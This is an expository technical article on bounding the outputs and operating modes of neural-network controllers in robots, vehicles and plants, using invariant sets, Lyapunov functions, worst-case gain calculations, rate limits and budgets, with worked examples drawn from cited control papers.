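# Limiting learned controllers with bounded outputs and fixed operating modes

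## What is being limited, and what a limit has to guarantee

A learned controller gets its behaviour at least partly from training, usually of a neural network, instead of from equations that an engineer wrote down. Developers use learned controllers in robot arms, vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant because a trained network can compensate for effects that are hard to model, such as friction or a changing payload. Engineers cannot tell from a network's weights what it will command in every situation, but they can limit it in two simple ways. They can restrict its output to a number between fixed limits, or they can let it only choose among operating modes, each a control law or command that they prepared in advance and that the network cannot alter. Whether either method keeps the machine safe depends at least as much on the machine's physics and the rest of the controller as on the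 network.

### The control loop

A car with cruise control contains all the relevant parts. The car on its road is the plant, which is the physical system under control. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will move; for cruise control, the speed alone is enough. The controller reads the speed, compares it with the speed the driver chose, and sets the throttle. The throttle changes the speed, which the controller then uses to adjust the throttle, so the car and controller form a closed loop. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that simple causal reasoning is difficult in such a loop because each part influences the other, so one has to analyse the loop as a whole.

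A digital controller reads the sensors, computes a command and holds it constant until the next reading. The time between readings is the sampling period. *Computer Control*, by Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén, simulates the positioning arm of a disk drive with different sampling periods. In units where the design frequency of the loop is 1, a period of 0.3 gives almost the same motion as a continuous controller, while a period of 1.4 makes the loop unstable under the same control law. A limit on a learned output therefore has to keep the plant safe for as long as each command is held.

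Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, supply a car with numbers. It weighs 1,600 kg, its throttle runs from 0 to 1, and in fourth gear it needs a throttle of about 0.17 to hold 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a flat road. Near that speed the car obeys

$$\dot v = -0.0101\,v + 1.32\,u,$$

where $v$ is the deviation from 20 m/s and $u$ the deviation of the throttle from 0.17. Suppose a learned component may add at most 0.1 to the throttle, and that it adds 0.1 for ever. With nothing else in control, the speed settles where the right-hand side is zero, about 13 m/s too high. (The straight-line approximation exaggerates here; the full equations of the same model give about 10 m/s.) Now add an ordinary feedback law that cuts the throttle by 0.5 for every metre per second of excess speed. The same learned output then shifts the speed by 0.2 m/s. A limit of 0.1 on the throttle has no safety meaning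 until one knows the loop around it.

### Safe sets, invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

The safe set is the set of plant states that count as acceptable. Engineers usually write it as an inequality,

$$S = \{x : \varphi(x) \ge 0\},$$

and one can picture it as a field with a fence around it. For a car driving towards a wall, $\varphi$ is simply the distance left. But a state can lie inside the fence and already be lost. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour: it has not crashed, and no braking will help.

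What one wants is an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside:

$$x(t_0) \in I \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in I \text{ for all } t \ge t_0 .$$

A set of states is invariant if the plant's motion never points outwards at the set's edge. If an invariant set lies within the safe set, a plant that starts inside it always stays in acceptable states. (Hobbs and colleagues call the acceptable states the constraint set and keep "safe set" for an invariant part of it.) For the car and the wall, with acceleration between −1 and 1 in suitable units, the largest set that any controller can keep invariant contains the approaching states with speed at most $\sqrt{2d}$ at distance $d$. At distance 2, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most 2.

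Invariant sets are hard to find by inspection, and a Lyapunov function is the usual tool. It is an energy-like function of the state that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and that never increases as the plant moves:

$$V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne 0, \qquad V(0) = 0, \qquad \dot V(x) \le 0 .$$

The function $V$ can be pictured as a bowl, and the system's state as a marble rolling in it with friction. The marble crosses the bowl's contour lines only inwards, so each contour encloses an invariant set. If $V$ strictly decreases everywhere except at the bottom, the marble also settles there. Hobbs and colleagues use $V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2$ for a damped mass on a spring with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$. Its derivative along the motion is $\dot V = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The ellipse $V \le 1$ fits inside the square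 where position and velocity are both within ±1, so if that square is the safe set, any motion that starts in the ellipse stays safe for ever.

### Where the learned component sits

Authority is how much a learned component's output is allowed to affect the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) separates authority from capability and allows a powerful component to propose any output, as long as something else determines how much of it reaches the machine. How much authority a limit leaves depends on where the component sits in the loop, which is usually one of four places.

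Direct command, where the network's output goes straight to the throttle, motor or control surface, is the arrangement most exposed to the network's mistakes. The output is easy to bound, either by clamping it with a function such as $\max(-1, \min(1,u))$ or by squashing it smoothly with a hyperbolic tangent. This caps the force at each instant, but the cap is often no tighter than the actuator's own limit. It does not restrict when the force acts, for how long or in which direction, and there is no conventional controller to counteract a mistake.

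More often the network adds a correction to the command of a conventional controller, which is called residual control. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026), Kim, Kwon and colleagues built one such system for a six-joint robot arm with a control period of 0.02 seconds. A model-based controller tracks the path, an observer estimates outside disturbances, and the trained network adds torque to cancel what the observer misses. On the real arm this cut the tracking error on a circular path by 27.8 per cent. A bound on the correction limits how far the total command can depart from the conventional one, and the conventional controller keeps reducing the error, as in the cruise-control sum above. The bound's guarantee depends on the quality of the underlying controller. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid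 Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) adds a bounded correction to a frozen policy that was itself trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so even a very tight bound does not establish that the base policy is safe.

A network can also act indirectly, by choosing a setpoint (the target that the controller aims for) or a gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error). *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) moves a learned policy from torques to controller parameters because the admissible parameters form a convex region with flat faces, which is easy to enforce. In the earlier torque-level design it builds on, the safety filter, a runtime check that passes, alters or replaces each proposed action, reached an activation rate of about 70 per cent on arms with many joints. Bounding a gain keeps the network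 within a family of controllers that an engineer can examine beforehand. It does not bound the torque, since a modest gain multiplied by a large error can produce a large torque. It also does not limit how fast the gain changes, and a loop that is stable at every fixed gain in the range can become unstable when the gain keeps changing. Bounding a setpoint restricts only the target. For example, limiting a car's cruise speed to between 15 and 25 m/s does little to limit how hard it accelerates to reach that speed, and 25 m/s may still be too fast in fog.

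Finally, the network may be allowed only to pick a mode. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that come close to this. They divide the state space into cells, assign each cell one action from a finite list, and hold that action until the next update. The list limits the controller, and an engineer can check every action on it, but the controller still chooses when to use each action and in what order. Full braking is a good mode but a bad choice with a lorry close behind, and switching among modes that are each safe can produce unsafe motion.

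### Why bounded outputs can have unbounded effects

Some plants accumulate their inputs. Suppose a spacecraft moving in a straight line has a thruster that can change its speed by at most 0.01 m/s every second, a push that a passenger would hardly notice. Held for an hour, that push produces a speed of 36 m/s and a displacement of 65 kilometres, even though the controller's output stays within its limits throughout. The cruise-control car's speed stays bounded only because air drag grows with speed.

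Tightening the limit can reduce safety if the same limit applies to recovery, because it reduces the available braking as well as the acceleration. In the wall example, halving the permitted acceleration in both directions lowers the highest safe speed at any given distance by about 30 per cent, so the invariant set shrinks and some previously safe states become unsafe. This is one reason to limit only the learned component and leave the actuator's full range available to the conventional controller or the fallback controller, the simple verified controller that takes over when something goes wrong.

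Kresse and colleagues point out that the action responsible for a violation may come many steps before it, so a filter that looks one step ahead can block the last action in the chain and still be too late. Zheng and colleagues describe failures in which individually plausible decisions together break a safety requirement, which inspecting single outputs will not catch.

A learned component can also cause harm that the safe set doesn't rule out. For example, it can keep the car's speed within 0.2 m/s of the target while constantly moving the throttle back and forth, which wears out the linkage and wastes fuel. Harmful behaviour that satisfies the constraints as written or as modelled matters more with a trained component than with a hand-written one, because training searches for outputs that score well. If a harmful sequence inside the limits scores better than a harmless one, training tends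 to favour it, and the limits do nothing to prevent this.

### Proofs for all outputs and proofs for one network

Turning a bound on outputs into a bound on outcomes takes a proof about the closed loop. One way is to forget that there is a network. An all-outputs proof replaces it with an arbitrary signal $w$ within the limits and shows that no such signal can drive the plant out of the safe set. The spring example shows how. Let a learned component push the mass with a force $w$ of its choosing. The rate of change of $V$ becomes

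$$\dot V = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2 + (0.2x_1 + 2.2x_2)\,w .$$

If $|w| \le 0.37$, $\dot V$ is never positive on the edge of the ellipse $V = 1$, even with the worst sign of $w$ at each point. The ellipse is therefore invariant under every sequence of pushes within that bound. The argument uses no property of the network, so the result still holds if the network is retrained or replaced by an adversary. Hobbs and colleagues similarly claim that a safety filter does not have to be verified again when the main controller changes, and that verification does not get harder as that controller grows more complex.

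A guarantee that holds for any network output still depends on a model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues say it is invalid where the real system deviates significantly from that model. The robot-arm proof of Kim and colleagues covers arbitrary policy outputs, but it assumes that the conventional controller behaves well in a region they did not compute, and it uses constants estimated from simulation. They tested the bound by replacing the trained policy with one that applied the maximum admissible torque in the same direction as the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical bound with the limit on and grew strongly with it off.

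A proof that covers all possible outputs leads to a conservative limit, because it has to allow for a network that always pushes the wrong way, while a trained one mostly pushes the right way. For the robot arm, the strict bound allowed about 0.04 newton-metres at a typical error, but the disturbances that needed cancelling were on the scale of whole newton-metres. Kim and colleagues therefore deployed a looser limit and accepted a guarantee that allowed larger errors.

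A network-specific proof lets the controller use much more of the actuator's range, because it relies on what that particular network does. Kresse and colleagues start from a box of possible initial states, look up which action the controller takes there, compute a larger box that is guaranteed to contain every state the plant could reach, and repeat. If no box, and no motion between boxes, touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If the boxes stop adding new states, it is safe for all time. A controller that fails the check may still be safe, because the boxes overestimate what the plant can reach. The proof holds only for one set of weights. Retraining changes the policy everywhere and can introduce new failures, so Kresse and colleagues patch only the cells where the controller fails. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) stops training and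 keeps the weights fixed while a solver looks for a proof, then resumes training if the solver fails.

Changes in the surroundings can invalidate either kind of proof. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) presents a method for handling obstacles that appear after certification. The method repairs the certificate near the new obstacle and, if necessary, changes the policy too. It succeeded on all the paper's benchmarks, taking tens of seconds on average, but reduced performance by 16.2 per cent. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases.

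Much practical work combines the two kinds. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (2018) certifies every policy whose output changes no faster than set bounds allow as its inputs change, so a retrained network only has to be checked against those bounds. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a conventional controller that tolerates any error up to a stated size, then certifies that a network imitating it stays within that error. If the disturbances are random, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

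*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the clearest example of separating the proof that a limit is safe from the check that a network obeys it. Its running example is a cruise control that follows another car. An envelope defines the permitted accelerations. Full braking is always allowed, and any other acceleration is allowed only when the distance and relative speed satisfy certain conditions. A proof in a logic for physical systems shows that no sequence of accelerations within the envelope leads to a collision. A separate tool then checks that a given network's outputs always stay within the envelope. This check alone would not establish safety, because it involves no physics, but it is the only part that has to be repeated after retraining. The same envelope can instead run in the car as a monitor. The network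 then needs no check, but the monitor has to overrule any output outside the envelope while the car is driving.

### The order of work

These dependencies suggest an order of work. The engineer first defines the hazard, because the safe set is derived from it and every later proof will miss whatever the safe set leaves out. The engineer then sets the limit to the largest control authority that can be proved safe for every output within it, using a model with realistic error margins. If the component selects modes, the next step is to fix the list of modes and check the transitions between them as well as the modes themselves. The fallback comes last, along with the set of states from which it can recover. This step often means revising the limit, which may turn out to let the plant leave that set between two samples.

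Verification of the trained network comes only at this stage, and it covers only the claims that the limits do not already guarantee. The last step is an adversarial test, in which the tester removes the trained network and searches for the worst sequence of outputs that the limits allow, on the real machine or on a simulator more detailed than the model used in the proof. If a sequence breaks a proven bound, the model was wrong. If one causes harm without breaking any bound, the hazard analysis was incomplete, and the work restarts from that analysis.

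## Setting a fixed limit on a scalar output

The simplest limit lets a learned component output any number between $-U$ and $U$. To choose $U$, the engineer first decides how far the plant may stray from its operating point. Wind, sensor error and other ordinary disturbances use up part of that tolerance, and the learned component may cause a deviation of at most the remainder, $D$. The engineer then computes the largest deviation that any sequence of outputs within the limit could produce. If it exceeds $D$, the engineer lowers $U$ until it no longer does. The calculation needs no information about the network because it covers every output the limit allows.

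### The worst-case gain

The largest deviation has an exact formula if the learned output acts on a linear system, meaning one whose response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. (The system here includes any conventional controller that stays active around the plant.) Give such a system one short kick of unit size and record the motion that follows, $h(t)$, which engineers call the impulse response. Any input amounts to a series of kicks, and the deviation at a given moment is the sum of what remains of each. An adversary who wants the largest deviation at that moment gives every kick the sign that makes its remaining effect positive. The total is then

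$$|y|_{\max} = U\int_0^\infty |h(t)|\,dt .$$

The integral is the worst-case gain. *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) proves the result for sampled systems, where a sum replaces the integral. The proof also constructs the worst input, which follows the sign of the time-reversed impulse response. If the impulse response changes sign, this input jumps between $+U$ and $-U$. A constant input is the worst case only if the impulse response never changes sign. The worst-case gain then equals the static gain, which is the deviation per unit of constant input.

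A computer has to cut the sum off somewhere, and *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) gives upper and lower bounds on the missing tail, so an engineer can compute the gain to any desired accuracy. If several capped outputs act on the same plant, their worst cases add up, according to a formula in *Polyhedral Estimation of L-1 and L-infinity Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems* (2022), so components that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

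### A worked example

Suppose a long, light crane arm sways about once a second. A steady sideways push of 1 N deflects its tip by 1 mm, and the arm tolerates a deflection of 100 mm, so it can carry a steady sideways load of 100 N. A learned component meant to damp the sway may push with up to 10 N, which appears to leave a tenfold safety margin under steady loading.

The tip obeys

$$\ddot y + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot y + \omega^2 y = \omega^2 u,$$

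where $y$ is the deflection in millimetres, $u$ the push in newtons and $\omega = 2\pi$ radians per second. The damping ratio $\zeta$ measures how quickly the sway dies out, and here it is 0.05, a plausible value for a light structure. The impulse response is a decaying sine wave,

$$h(t) = \frac{\omega}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\; e^{-\zeta\omega t}\sin\!\left(\omega\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}\;t\right),$$

which changes sign at every half-swing. One can therefore integrate its absolute value one half-swing at a time. The first half-swing contributes $1+p$, where $p = e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$, and each later one contributes $p$ times as much as the one before it. The contributions form a geometric series:

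$$\int_0^\infty |h|\,dt = (1+p)(1+p+p^2+\dots) = \frac{1+p}{1-p} = \coth\!\left(\frac{\pi\zeta}{2\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right).$$

With $\zeta = 0.05$, $p$ is 0.854 and the worst-case gain is about 12.7. An output capped at 10 N can therefore push the tip to 127 mm if it alternates in time with the arm's sway. The safe cap is 100/12.7, or about 7.8 N, which is 7.8 per cent of the steady load the arm tolerates.

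Ordinary tests can miss this. If a tester suddenly applies and holds the full 10 N, the tip overshoots to 18.5 mm and settles at 10 mm. The alternating push builds up the sway gradually, and the tip passes 100 mm only on the tenth half-swing, five seconds after the start. A 10 N sine wave at the resonant frequency comes closer but reaches only about 100 mm. *The ℓ∞ induced norm* shows that the worst-case gain of a stable system is at most $2n+1$ times the largest gain for any sine wave, where $n$ is the number of poles (two for the arm). Engineers who have only frequency measurements can use this bound as a safe correction, but it is crude and would cut the arm's cap to 2 N.

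*BIBO stability integral (L∞-gain) for second-order systems with numerator dynamics* (2001) proves that, for a class of systems that includes the arm, a feedback rule can generate the worst disturbance from the current state. A learned component could therefore produce this disturbance without tracking time or planning ahead. For the arm, the rule is to push as hard as possible in whatever direction the tip is already moving. A good vibration damper pushes against the motion, so a network that learned damping with one sign wrong would apply the worst disturbance instead.

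The safe cap depends heavily on damping. With $\zeta = 0.7$, the worst-case gain is only 1.10 and the cap rises to 91 N. If the real arm's damping ratio is 0.03 instead of 0.05, the gain is 21 and the supposedly safe 7.8 N can produce 166 mm. The engineer should therefore compute the cap from the lowest damping the machine might have, allowing for wear, temperature and load. Adding damping with a conventional controller first also helps, because the learned component can then apply much more force at the same level of safety.

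A nonlinear plant has no single impulse response, so the engineer can instead calculate the cap from the edge of an invariant set. At each point on the edge, the engineer divides the rate at which the plant loses energy by the rate at which one unit of input could add it. The smallest of these ratios is the cap. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2026) proves this for neural-network models of physical systems. The guarantee extends from the model to the real machine only if the engineer can bound the mismatch between them and subtract that bound from the margin.

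The ellipse argument for the damped spring worked the same way and gave a cap of 0.37. For the same spring and safe set, the impulse response gives a cap of 0.72 if the spring starts at rest. The 0.37 cap covers every starting state inside the ellipse, but it depends on the choice of ellipse, and another shape might allow a higher one.

### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how fast the output may change, and engineers often add one to prevent jerky commands. Whether it also prevents resonance depends on the numbers. To swing from $-U$ to $+U$ in time with the resonance, the output has to change by $2U$ within half a period, which lasts $\pi/\omega$ seconds. A limit $R$ therefore blocks the full swing only if

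$$R < \frac{2U\omega}{\pi}.$$

For the crane arm with a 10 N cap, this threshold is 40 N per second. A limit of 200 N per second, at which the push takes a tenth of a second to reverse, reduces the worst deflection only from 127 to about 125 mm. At 40 N per second, the output can just manage a triangular wave of full height, and the worst deflection drops to about 84 mm, so the 10 N cap is safe with this rate limit.

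*On Computing the Worst-Case Norm of Convolution Systems* (Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai, 2005) shows how to compute the worst case exactly when both the size of the input and its rate of change are limited. One of its two methods divides time into small steps and treats the input at each step as an unknown. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation that computers solve reliably, then finds the permitted input with the largest final effect. For an example system with a static gain of 1, an input bound of 1 and a rate limit of 1 per second, the worst-case gain is 1.03. Without the rate limit, it is 1.43.

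A rate limit also slows helpful corrections. If it is applied after the point where the fallback controller takes over, it slows the fallback too. At 40 N per second, the crane arm would need a quarter of a second just to withdraw a full 10 N push. The limit should apply only to the learned component's channel, so that a takeover can remove the learned output at once.

### Budgets for plants that accumulate

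In a plant that purely accumulates its inputs, such as a ship's heading under a constant rudder angle or the level of a tank, the impulse response does not decay to zero. Its integral is infinite, so no cap above zero is safe indefinitely.

Suppose a learned component may adjust the inflow of a tank by up to 2 litres per minute, and the tank tolerates 60 litres too much or too little. The cap alone keeps the tank safe for only 30 minutes. A cumulative budget can remedy this, with a separate counter that adds up the adjustments and blocks any that would take the net total past 60 litres. The counter should use measured flow, because a valve that delivers slightly more than the command could otherwise overfill the tank while the counter read zero. Feedback is another remedy. If a conventional controller changes the inflow by 0.5 litres per minute to correct each litre of error, the learned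 component can never shift the level by more than 4 litres.

A budget has to account for how the effects of the controller's outputs accumulate in the plant. If a budget limits the net change in speed of the spacecraft with the weak thruster to 0.1 m/s, the spacecraft can still drift 360 metres in an hour, so its position needs a separate limit.

Budgets that reset at fixed times also allow two full allowances close together. If a drug allowance resets at midnight, a component can give one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. A rolling window, which always counts the previous 24 hours, prevents this. If the body removes a drug with a constant half-life, one can also calculate the most that can build up. With a half-life of six hours, the worst-case gain (the maximum amount in the body divided by the maximum infusion rate) is about 8.7 hours, so a cap of 1 mg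 per hour keeps the amount in the body below 8.7 mg however long the infusion runs.

A cap on each decision is weaker than any of these budgets, because it does not limit the number of decisions. A 2026 proposal for numerical limits on AI agents illustrates its method with a fictional hospital, where no single decision may reallocate more than 15 per cent of current intensive-care capacity. Five reallocations of the full 15 per cent in a row leave $0.85^5$, or 44 per cent, of the beds, and ten leave 20 per cent. Each decision obeys the rule, so a checker that examines them one at a time approves them all. Repetition also defeats such caps in machines, as it did with the automatic trim of the Boeing 737 MAX.

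The same fictional hospital requires ventilator assignments to leave at least two units in reserve. Unlike the bed rule, this rule holds after any number of decisions because it limits the state of the hospital. The bed rule could also set a minimum number of beds that no decision may reallocate. Alternatively, it could limit the total reallocation in any 24 hours to 15 per cent of the capacity at the start of that period.

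### Squashing and clipping

Squashing caps the output inside the network, where the last layer is a hyperbolic tangent that turns any number $z$ from the earlier layers into $u = U\tanh z$. Clipping caps the output after it leaves the network. Both give the same bound when everything works, but they behave differently when the software fails.

The tangent layer still limits its output after bad retraining and most corruption of the weights, because the hyperbolic tangent of any finite number lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't protect against faults in the code that runs after it, such as a wrong scale factor or confused units. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) places the bound even deeper in the learned component. The correction is the product of a gain, a set of weights and a set of features, each with its own maximum, so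 the product has a maximum too. The weights keep changing while the robot runs, so the bound depends on the code that trims them after every update.

An external clip still works under all of these faults if it is the last step before the actuator, runs on separate hardware and stores its own copy of the limit. A clip in the same program as the network can fail together with it. Dividing zero by zero produces "not a number", a special value for which greater-than and less-than tests are always false, so even a separate clip can let it through if it relies on those tests. A clip also cannot detect an output that has frozen at a permitted value, so the system needs a separate timeout. A sensible design uses the hyperbolic tangent so that the network trains with the limit in place, and bases the safety argument on an external clip.

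A clip may change a network's behaviour more than expected if the network was trained without it. LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, clips each component of a command separately to ±1. *FreeSpeed* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up or slowing down trained robot policies, found that 59.7 per cent of actions exceeded this range at a fixed 2× speed. Clipping components separately can also change an action's direction. For example, clipping the command (2, 1) to (1, 1) turns the movement by 18 degrees. The *FreeSpeed* experiments avoided this by widening the simulated range to ±4. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine it would invalidate any cap calculated from the plant.

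Scaling down the whole command until its length is within the limit preserves its direction without requiring a wider limit. In *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow*, Yang and Das (2026) scale the final velocity command of a simulated magnetic microrobot this way.

In residual control, applying the hyperbolic tangent to the sum of the conventional command and the learned correction distorts the conventional command even when the correction is zero. A command of 0.9, for example, becomes $\tanh 0.9 = 0.72$. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by drawing actions from a bell curve cut off at the limits, so the most likely action is exactly the conventional one when the average correction is zero. Applying the tangent only to the correction and clipping the sum also leaves a conventional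 command within the limits unchanged when the correction is zero.

When the two outputs are added, the learned correction must still leave the conventional controller enough of the actuator's range. If that range is ±10 and the controller needs −10 to brake, a learned correction of +3 removes 30 per cent of the braking. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) face this problem in a simulated F-18 recovering from a spin. A learned policy with limited authority supplies the main command to the control surfaces, and a robust feedback law corrects it. The stability proof assumes that the error in the learned command is bounded, and it requires feedback strong enough to outweigh the largest such error. In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting conditions, the aircraft consistently reached the target attitude.

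### How tight limits perform

Most recent residual controllers have limits chosen by trial, without a worst-case calculation. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji, 2026) describes one such case in unusual detail. The simulated robot uses three cables to move a patient's leg. A conventional controller computes the torques from a model, and a trained network may add up to 5, 3 and 2 newton-metres at the three joints. When the masses were changed and random disturbances were added, the network's correction reduced the average position error by 42 per cent, from 22 to 13 mm.

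The network's output came within 5 per cent of its limit at one joint for only 0.2 per cent of the run, and never did at the other two. But when Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji trained five new networks with the same limits, one ended up close to a limit in 99.8 per cent of samples, with about twice the error of the other four. An engineer should therefore log how often the output is near its limit. A high figure can mean that the limit is too tight for the task or, as it probably did here, that training has gone wrong.

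Tightening the limit did little harm to accuracy. Halving the original network's output raised its error from 7.2 to 7.7 mm in a separate test and kept the joints about one degree further from their end stops. Networks trained from scratch with limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the original had errors of 12.3, 13.2 and 15.4 mm, respectively. Each limit had only one training run, so this ranking could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that looser limits improve control.

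Yang and Das found a clearer optimum when they limited a learned correction to a fixed fraction of a microrobot's top speed. The robot pushes a cell along a curve through flowing liquid. It mostly failed with a limit of 5 per cent, worked best with 15 per cent, and was less reliable with 30 per cent. The failures at 5 per cent are unsurprising, because that limit allows a correction of 2.5 pixels per second along each axis against a flow of up to 10.8. The network can act only while the robot touches the cell, so the conventional controller handles the approach.

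A controller can also need other rules besides a bound. In simulations for *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, the friction under a four-legged robot suddenly rose to 2.1 times its normal value. With an unbounded correction, the robot did not regain half of its lost performance within 4,500 time steps. Adding a bound reduced the recovery time to about 3,800 steps. Also weakening any correction that opposed the original policy's command reduced it to about 450, and adding two rules that adjusted the correction's strength reduced it to 189. Weakening opposing corrections assumes that the original policy still pushes in the right direction after the change, which a fault could make false.

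Limiting torque does not by itself keep the leg robot within its joint limits. On a circular path not used in training, the network's corrections reduced the position error by 45 per cent, but the number of joint readings outside the permitted range rose from 44 to 101, even though every correction was within its torque limit. This could happen because the training reward penalised position error and large corrections but not joint-limit violations.

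If the actuators are too weak, a network's correction can increase the error instead of reducing it. When Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji capped the force of each cable at 70 N, the robot's error was 13 mm with the network and 21 mm without it. At 50 N, the error was 74 mm with the network and 39 mm without it, because the cables could no longer deliver the combined torques commanded by the two controllers. A torque limit that works with strong motors therefore needs rechecking if the motors weaken or the software starts to restrict their force.

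It is hard to choose one limit that suits every situation, because a limit large enough to cancel a strong disturbance also allows a large mistake when there is no disturbance. Some designs, including the robot arm of Kim and colleagues, therefore let the limit vary with the state of the machine.

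## Letting the limit vary with the state of the machine

A fixed limit has to be safe in the plant's most vulnerable state, so it is tighter than necessary in most others. For the damped spring with the ellipse $V = 1$, the cap of 0.37 comes from states where friction drains little energy and a push adds a lot. The mass is also on the ellipse when it crosses the centre at a speed of 0.95, but friction there drains energy so fast that even a push of 0.87 cannot carry it outside. A push against the motion would only slow the mass, so the argument sets no limit on such a push at that point.

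Fixed limits also complicate training. *Policy Decorator* (2024), which improves a trained robot policy by adding learned corrections, found that too small a bound on the corrections can hurt final performance, while too large a bound increases the amount of data needed for training. A limit that varies with the machine's state can be loose where the rest of the controller could undo a mistake and tight elsewhere.

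### Deriving the limit for a robot arm

The conventional controller in Kim and colleagues' six-joint arm uses model predictive control. In every control period, it finds the short sequence of torques that minimizes a cost function and applies only the first. It also subtracts the observer's estimate of the disturbance and the network's estimate, $a$, of the part the observer missed.

The derivation uses the lowest achievable cost, $V(x)$, as a Lyapunov function. The tracking error $x$ consists of 12 numbers, the angle error and the speed error of each joint, and $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If $d$ is the disturbance that the observer missed and $k$ counts the control steps, the controller without the network is assumed to satisfy

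$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) \le -c\,\|x_k\|^2 + \gamma\,\|d_k\| .$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly the controller pulls the error back, and $\gamma$ measures how much each newton-metre of uncancelled disturbance can raise the cost. The pull grows with the square of the error, so the controller has little margin near the target and much more far from it.

The engineer now chooses a radius $r$ within which the error should settle. At that radius the pull can just balance a disturbance of $c\,r^2/\gamma$, and the proof reserves this amount as a budget for $d$. With the network switched on, the arm feels $d - a$ instead of $d$. Nobody can measure $d$ directly, but the triangle inequality bounds the combination:

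$$\|d - a\| \le \|d\| + \|a\| \le \frac{c\,r^2}{\gamma} + \|a\| .$$

The two sides of the first inequality are equal when the network's estimate has exactly the wrong sign, so that it adds to the disturbance. The cost cannot rise as long as $\gamma\|d-a\| \le c\|x\|^2$. Substituting the bound and solving for $\|a\|$ gives the limit

$$\|a\| \le \rho(x) = \frac{c}{\gamma}\left(\|x\|^2 - r^2\right)_+ ,$$

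where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Inside the radius $r$ the network may do nothing. Outside it, the network may use whatever pull remains after the budget.

The argument depends only on the length of $a$, not on the direction or timing of the network's output or on how the network was trained. A clip limits this length by scaling all six torques down by the same factor. It needs only the current error and three constants, so it takes almost no computing time.

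Kim and colleagues conclude that the error contracts to the region corresponding to $r$, but the inequality shows only that the cost does not rise. If the disturbance is at its maximum and the network's output is at its limit in the wrong direction, the bound on the change in cost is exactly zero at every error above $r$. The proof therefore does not rule out the arm staying at a large error indefinitely. Multiplying the limit by 0.9 would remove this possibility, because a tenth of the spare pull would always remain.

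### The price of a usable limit

For the arm, Kim and colleagues use $c = 9.65$, $\gamma = 2.02$ and $r = 0.05$. At an error of 0.1, which they consider typical of a transient, the limit is

$$\frac{9.65}{2.02}\,(0.1^2 - 0.05^2) \approx 0.036 \text{ newton-metres},$$

or about 0.04. The disturbances that the network should cancel are on the order of 1 newton-metre, so the exact limit would leave it almost powerless. Besides assuming the worst direction, the formula combines a weak pull with a high sensitivity, although the arm may never encounter both in the same state.

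Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied the limit by 3.5 and added a ceiling of 3.0 newton-metres:

$$\rho(x) = \min\left(3.5\,\frac{c}{\gamma}\left(\|x\|^2 - r^2\right)_+,\; 3.0\right).$$

This allows 0.125 newton-metres at an error of 0.1 and reaches the ceiling at an error of about 0.43. Their formula for the enlarged certified radius is

$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + \frac{\gamma\,\rho_{\max}}{c}} = \sqrt{0.05^2 + \frac{2.02 \times 3.0}{9.65}} \approx 0.79 ,$$

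where $\rho_{\max}$ is the ceiling. The certified radius is thus almost 16 times as large as before. If the whole error were in the angle of one joint, a radius of 0.05 would mean 3 degrees and a radius of 0.79 would mean 45 degrees. The same formula gives the radius for other ceilings:

| Ceiling on the learned torque (N·m) | Certified error radius | Equivalent angle error in a single joint |
|---|---|---|
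| 0 | 0.05 | 3° |
| 0.036 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 11° |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 26° |
| 3.0 | 0.79 | 45° |

The factor of 3.5 does not appear in this formula, so a factor of 1.1 or 35 would give the same certified radius, although Kim and colleagues describe the factor as a trade-off between a tight envelope and authority. With any factor above 1, the permitted torque exceeds the spare pull as soon as the error passes $r$, and the proof works again only where the ceiling has stopped the torque from growing. A fixed limit of 3.0 newton-metres would also have a certified radius of 0.79, so letting the limit vary does not improve the certified radius in the deployed design. The practical benefit is that it keeps a faulty network from applying much torque while the arm is close to its path.

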